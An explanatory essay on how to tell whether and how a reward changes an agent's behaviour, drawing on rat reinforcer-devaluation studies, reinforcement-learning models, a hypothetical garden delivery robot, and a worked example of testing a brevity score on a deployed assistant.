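Cursor's engineers could trace Composer's behaviour to its reward because they ran the training themselves. A neighbour who sees the delivery robot take the paving instead of crossing the flowers, as it used to, can't tell from watching what changed its route. The network might have read the penalty from an input or responded to a bad score in its memory. A planner might have recalculated the routes, another program might be rejecting the shortcut, or the weights might have changed.

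Psychologists faced this problem when studying rats. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food might press because it expects the food and wants it, or because seeing the lever has come to trigger pressing. Researchers change how much the rat values the food to find out which, because they can't tell just by watching it press.

### Making the food unattractive

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of whether they pressed. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the other food in a control group. When the rats next had access to the lever, pressing it delivered no food, and the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. A general loss of appetite could not explain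 the difference, because both groups had learned to dislike a food and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

In a test without food, which psychologists call an extinction test, the rat cannot learn from pressing the lever that it now brings something unpleasant. To press less, the rat has to combine what it learned about the lever with what it learned separately about the food.

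An experiment in *Stimulus control of habits* shows why this precaution matters. The researchers gave some rats a drug that made them dislike the sugar pellets they had worked for. In the extinction test, these rats pressed the lever as much as the others. Once it delivered pellets again, they pressed less. Without the extinction test, the researchers might have concluded that the rats had used the pellets' new value from the start.

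In 1982 Adams reported that long training could remove the effect, so that rats kept pressing for a food they had come to dislike. Researchers call this pattern a habit, and pressing that follows the food's current value goal-directed. In this narrow sense, a delivery robot with a complete planner would be goal-directed, because it can change its route before making any trips under the penalty. A robot with a table listing 8 and 6 would behave like a rat with a habit.

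In 2005 the neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan attributed the two patterns to two kinds of reinforcement learning in one brain. A model-based system works like the robot's planner, and a model-free system like its table of stored values. They proposed that the brain relies on whichever system's estimates are less uncertain. Stored values take many trials to become reliable, so the model-based system controls behaviour early in training and the model-free system can take over later. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* notes that researchers have since used Adams's result as a key test of such models.

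Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, ran the experiment on a simulated animal whose learning they could switch off. Like the delivery robot that looked one step ahead, their agent predicts rewards for the next few steps and relies on a stored value after that. They trained it for between 1 and 40 sessions, stopped all learning, and then tested it with the food worth either 1 or −1. After 25 sessions, for example, the agent pressed less when the food was worth −1, even though it had learned nothing since training. The difference shrank with longer training. Their explanation is that the agent learns to predict the next step quickly but needs many sessions to learn long-run values, so the old values count for more as training continues.

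### Why habits proved hard to reproduce

The shift from goal-directed pressing to habit is less reliable than the early results suggested. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues gave rats extended training in which food depended on the number of presses (*Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, 2021). The rats remained goal-directed and appeared to become more sensitive to the food's value. Garr, Bushra and colleagues also found goal-directed pressing when food depended on the passage of time, regardless of how strongly the rate of pressing affected the rate of reward.

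Researchers have had more trouble creating habits in people through long training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist. This pattern did not differ significantly between students who had practised each signal 33 times and those who had practised it twice. Another attempt used up to 96 practice trials per signal and also failed to show that more training produced stronger habits. Two more failed to repeat the only published human demonstration, a study of 31 people by Tricomi and colleagues.

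Later attempts to repeat Tricomi's study found no effect of training length either, but many participants kept responding for a food after eating their fill of it. Some researchers concluded that these participants had formed habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected in *The evaluation of devaluation* that these participants still valued the food, perhaps because they wanted to save it for later.

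They replaced the food with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money. After one or three days of training, they told 107 students that one of the two would now cost them money. About two thirds of the students clearly adjusted their behaviour, with 77% doing so after three days of training and 56% after one. Habit formation predicts that fewer students would adjust after longer training.

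Students who rated the two pictures further apart in appeal after the announcement also changed their behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.32. This correlation supports the explanation but leaves most of the variation between people unexplained. A tester who finds that an agent ignores a new reward has similar difficulty identifying the cause, and should first check that the reward reached the agent.

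*Does time pressure reveal habits?* compared a devaluation test with one in which people give new responses to familiar signals, and the two tests gave different results. A single test may therefore be a poor basis for deciding what controls an action.

### From rats to software

Researchers have adapted these animal experiments for artificial agents. In the LoCA test, an agent first learns to head for the better of two goals. The researchers then change the reward at that goal so that the other becomes better, and let the agent gather experience only near the changed goal. *The LoCA Regret* measures how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the ideal when it starts elsewhere. MuZero did not fully pass the test.

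The agent keeps learning during the LoCA test, so several mechanisms could produce a good result. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* warns that the score shows whether an agent adapts but little else about model-based learning. To identify the mechanism, a tester has to control each way the reward could affect behaviour.

Software makes this much easier than it is with rats, because a tester can copy an agent and return it to an earlier state. Suppose the tester has a complete copy of the delivery robot and its software from before the owner added the penalty. Two duplicates of that copy go to identical junctions, one with the old reward function and one with the new. For the first comparison, the tester keeps everything else the same:

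- Both robots have the same weights, and no learning rule is running.
- Both receive the same observations, with any penalty field set to 0.
- Both have the same memory, and any scores they receive follow the old reward.
- Both use the same random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices.
- Any selector, meaning a program that screens or ranks the network's outputs, uses the old reward.

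The seed matters because a policy's actions can vary by chance. If a robot takes the short route with probability 0.69, two independent trips will follow different routes 43% of the time, even if the reward has no effect. If the software cannot repeat a run exactly, the tester should compare the old robot with itself over many trips to measure this variation.

If the two robots still behave differently, they must be using the reward in a calculation made while acting, such as a planner's search. By the earlier proof, a policy that does not use the reward in its calculation would behave the same in both. The tester then removes the restrictions one at a time.

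To test the reward input, the tester enters several penalties. A robot trained to use this input should switch to the paving when the penalty passes 2. A network whose weights for the input are untrained will either never switch or switch with no sensible relation to the penalty. Trying several values can also distinguish a robot that uses the penalty from a selector that bans crossings, because at a penalty of 1 the robot should still cross, while the selector would still block it.

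To test whether memory changed the behaviour, the tester lets the new scores accumulate over several trips. Erasing the whole memory afterwards would show whether the new route depends on it, but would also remove other information, such as a record of a locked gate. A more precise test replaces each 3 in the memory with the 8 that the trip would have earned under the old reward. The tester can also swap the scores of the two routes, much as Kwon and colleagues flipped scores in a prompt.

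For a given observation, a selector can change the robot's final action but not the network's proposals, so the tester records both. If the selector ranks proposals, switching it back to the old reward is often a better comparison than removing it, because choosing among several proposals can change behaviour under any scoring rule.

Finally, the tester allows learning and compares the weights before and after. A program can calculate a short fingerprint of each weight file, which will almost certainly differ if even one number has changed. The comparison must include any small set of added weights, such as those in the experiments of Mirtaheri and colleagues. Identical weights rule out an update. A change in the weights is not enough to show that the penalty caused the new behaviour, so the tester also needs a control robot that trains for just as long under the old reward.

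### What each mechanism predicts

The table gives the expected results for a penalty of 5, assuming each mechanism works as intended. The first delivery serves as the extinction test because the robot has not yet had a penalized crossing to learn from.

| How the penalty affects the route | First delivery | What brings back the route across the flowers | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reaches only the log | Flowers | The route never changed | Same |
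| A planner uses it | Paving | Restore the planner's old reward function | Same |
| The network reads it from an input it already knows how to use | Paving | Set the input to 0 | Same |
| The network learns from scores in memory | Flowers | Restore the old scores | Same |
| A selector rejects the short route | Paving | Remove the selector | Same |
| A learning rule updates the weights between deliveries | Flowers | Restore the old weights | Different |
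| Developers install a version trained with the penalty | Paving | Restore the old weights | Different |
| A selector and a newly trained version each avoid the flowers | Paving | Remove the selector and restore the old weights | Different |
| Scores in memory and updated weights each favour the paving | Flowers | Restore both the old scores and the old weights | Different |
| Developers train the network to use a new penalty field | Paving | Restore the old weights or set the field to 0 | Different |

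The last three rows show why the tester needs to try changes together as well as separately. If a selector and new weights both keep the robot off the flowers, removing either one leaves it on the paving. A tester who tried only single changes might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. By contrast, a robot with a newly trained penalty field needs both the new weights and the number in the field to stay on the paving, so removing either one changes its route.

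### "The assistant now optimizes for brevity"

Suppose a company starts scoring a deployed assistant's answers for brevity, subtracting one point for every 100 words. Over the next week, the average answer falls from 240 words to 180, and the average logged score rises from −2.4 to −1.8. The score would have risen whatever had shortened the answers, so the rise doesn't show that the assistant now optimizes for brevity.

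The engineers run the assistant again on a fixed set of saved questions, in case users had simply begun asking easier ones. The weights match the old file, and the assistant has no memory of earlier scores. However, two parts of the system changed that week. A ranking program now draws four answers and uses the brevity score to choose one, and a colleague separately added a request for concise answers to the system prompt. The engineers test all four combinations:

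| | Average words, ranking off | Average words, ranking on |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 240 | 205 |
| New prompt | 200 | 180 |

The score shortens answers by 35 words with the old prompt but by only 20 with the new one, so we cannot assign it a fixed share of the total 60-word drop. The network has not changed. It would be accurate to announce that a program uses the brevity score to choose among answers, and that a new prompt also makes them shorter.

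The result would be different if the prompt described the score and the network responded to that description. The engineers could change the line in the prompt to say that longer answers score higher, and see whether the assistant writes more. They could also try a line saying that the company scores a different assistant for brevity. This control resembles the rats that learned to dislike the food they had not worked for, because it mentions brevity but doesn't connect it to the tested assistant's own score. If the assistant's answers get shorter only when the line is about its own score, mentioning brevity cannot by itself explain the effect.

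Even this result would not show that the assistant has brevity as a goal. The network might treat the description as an instruction or aim for a high score as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues' experiments left a similar question open. The engineers' tests can show that information about the score affects the answers through the prompt, which is a narrower claim than the manager's.

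### Changes that only look like an effect of reward

A company often changes several things at once. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding assistant in early 2026 to three separate changes. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning from the context, and a new line in the system prompt limited the length of responses.

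Anthropic introduced the length limit on 16 April, alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. A user who noticed shorter answers that day could easily have attributed them to the new model, although Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure their effects. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limit on 20 April. Testing both models helped to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the new model.

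The memory bug was harder to find. Two unrelated changes made it difficult to reproduce, and Anthropic's staff took more than a week to confirm the cause. The company now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version it releases to the public. A tester using a slightly different build can miss the change that users are seeing, or find one that doesn't affect them.

In the garden, a tester could attribute the robot's change in behaviour to the penalty when the robot is really avoiding the sensor mat that counts crossings. To check, the tester can put the same mat in both gardens and disconnect it from the scoring program in one.

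### Real effects that a test can miss

A reward can also influence an agent's calculation without changing its behaviour. With a penalty of 1, a robot with a planner still crosses the flowers, so a tester who looked only at the route would wrongly conclude that the planner had ignored the penalty. Likewise, an assistant that already answers yes-or-no questions in one word cannot become briefer. The test needs a case where the old and new rewards favour different actions.

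The test also needs to last long enough for learning to show. If a robot needs several penalized crossings to change its route, a test that stopped after one delivery would make it look unresponsive. Even a long test can miss a working learning rule if the robot never tries the action that earns the new reward.

Opposing changes can also hide each other. If a new model writes 30 more words and a brevity score removes 30, the average length stays the same. Testing the new model with and without the score would reveal both effects.

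Detecting a small effect requires many trials. Suppose a brevity score lowers an assistant's success rate on programming tasks from 70% to 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the engineers would need roughly 3,700 independent attempts with the score and as many without it.
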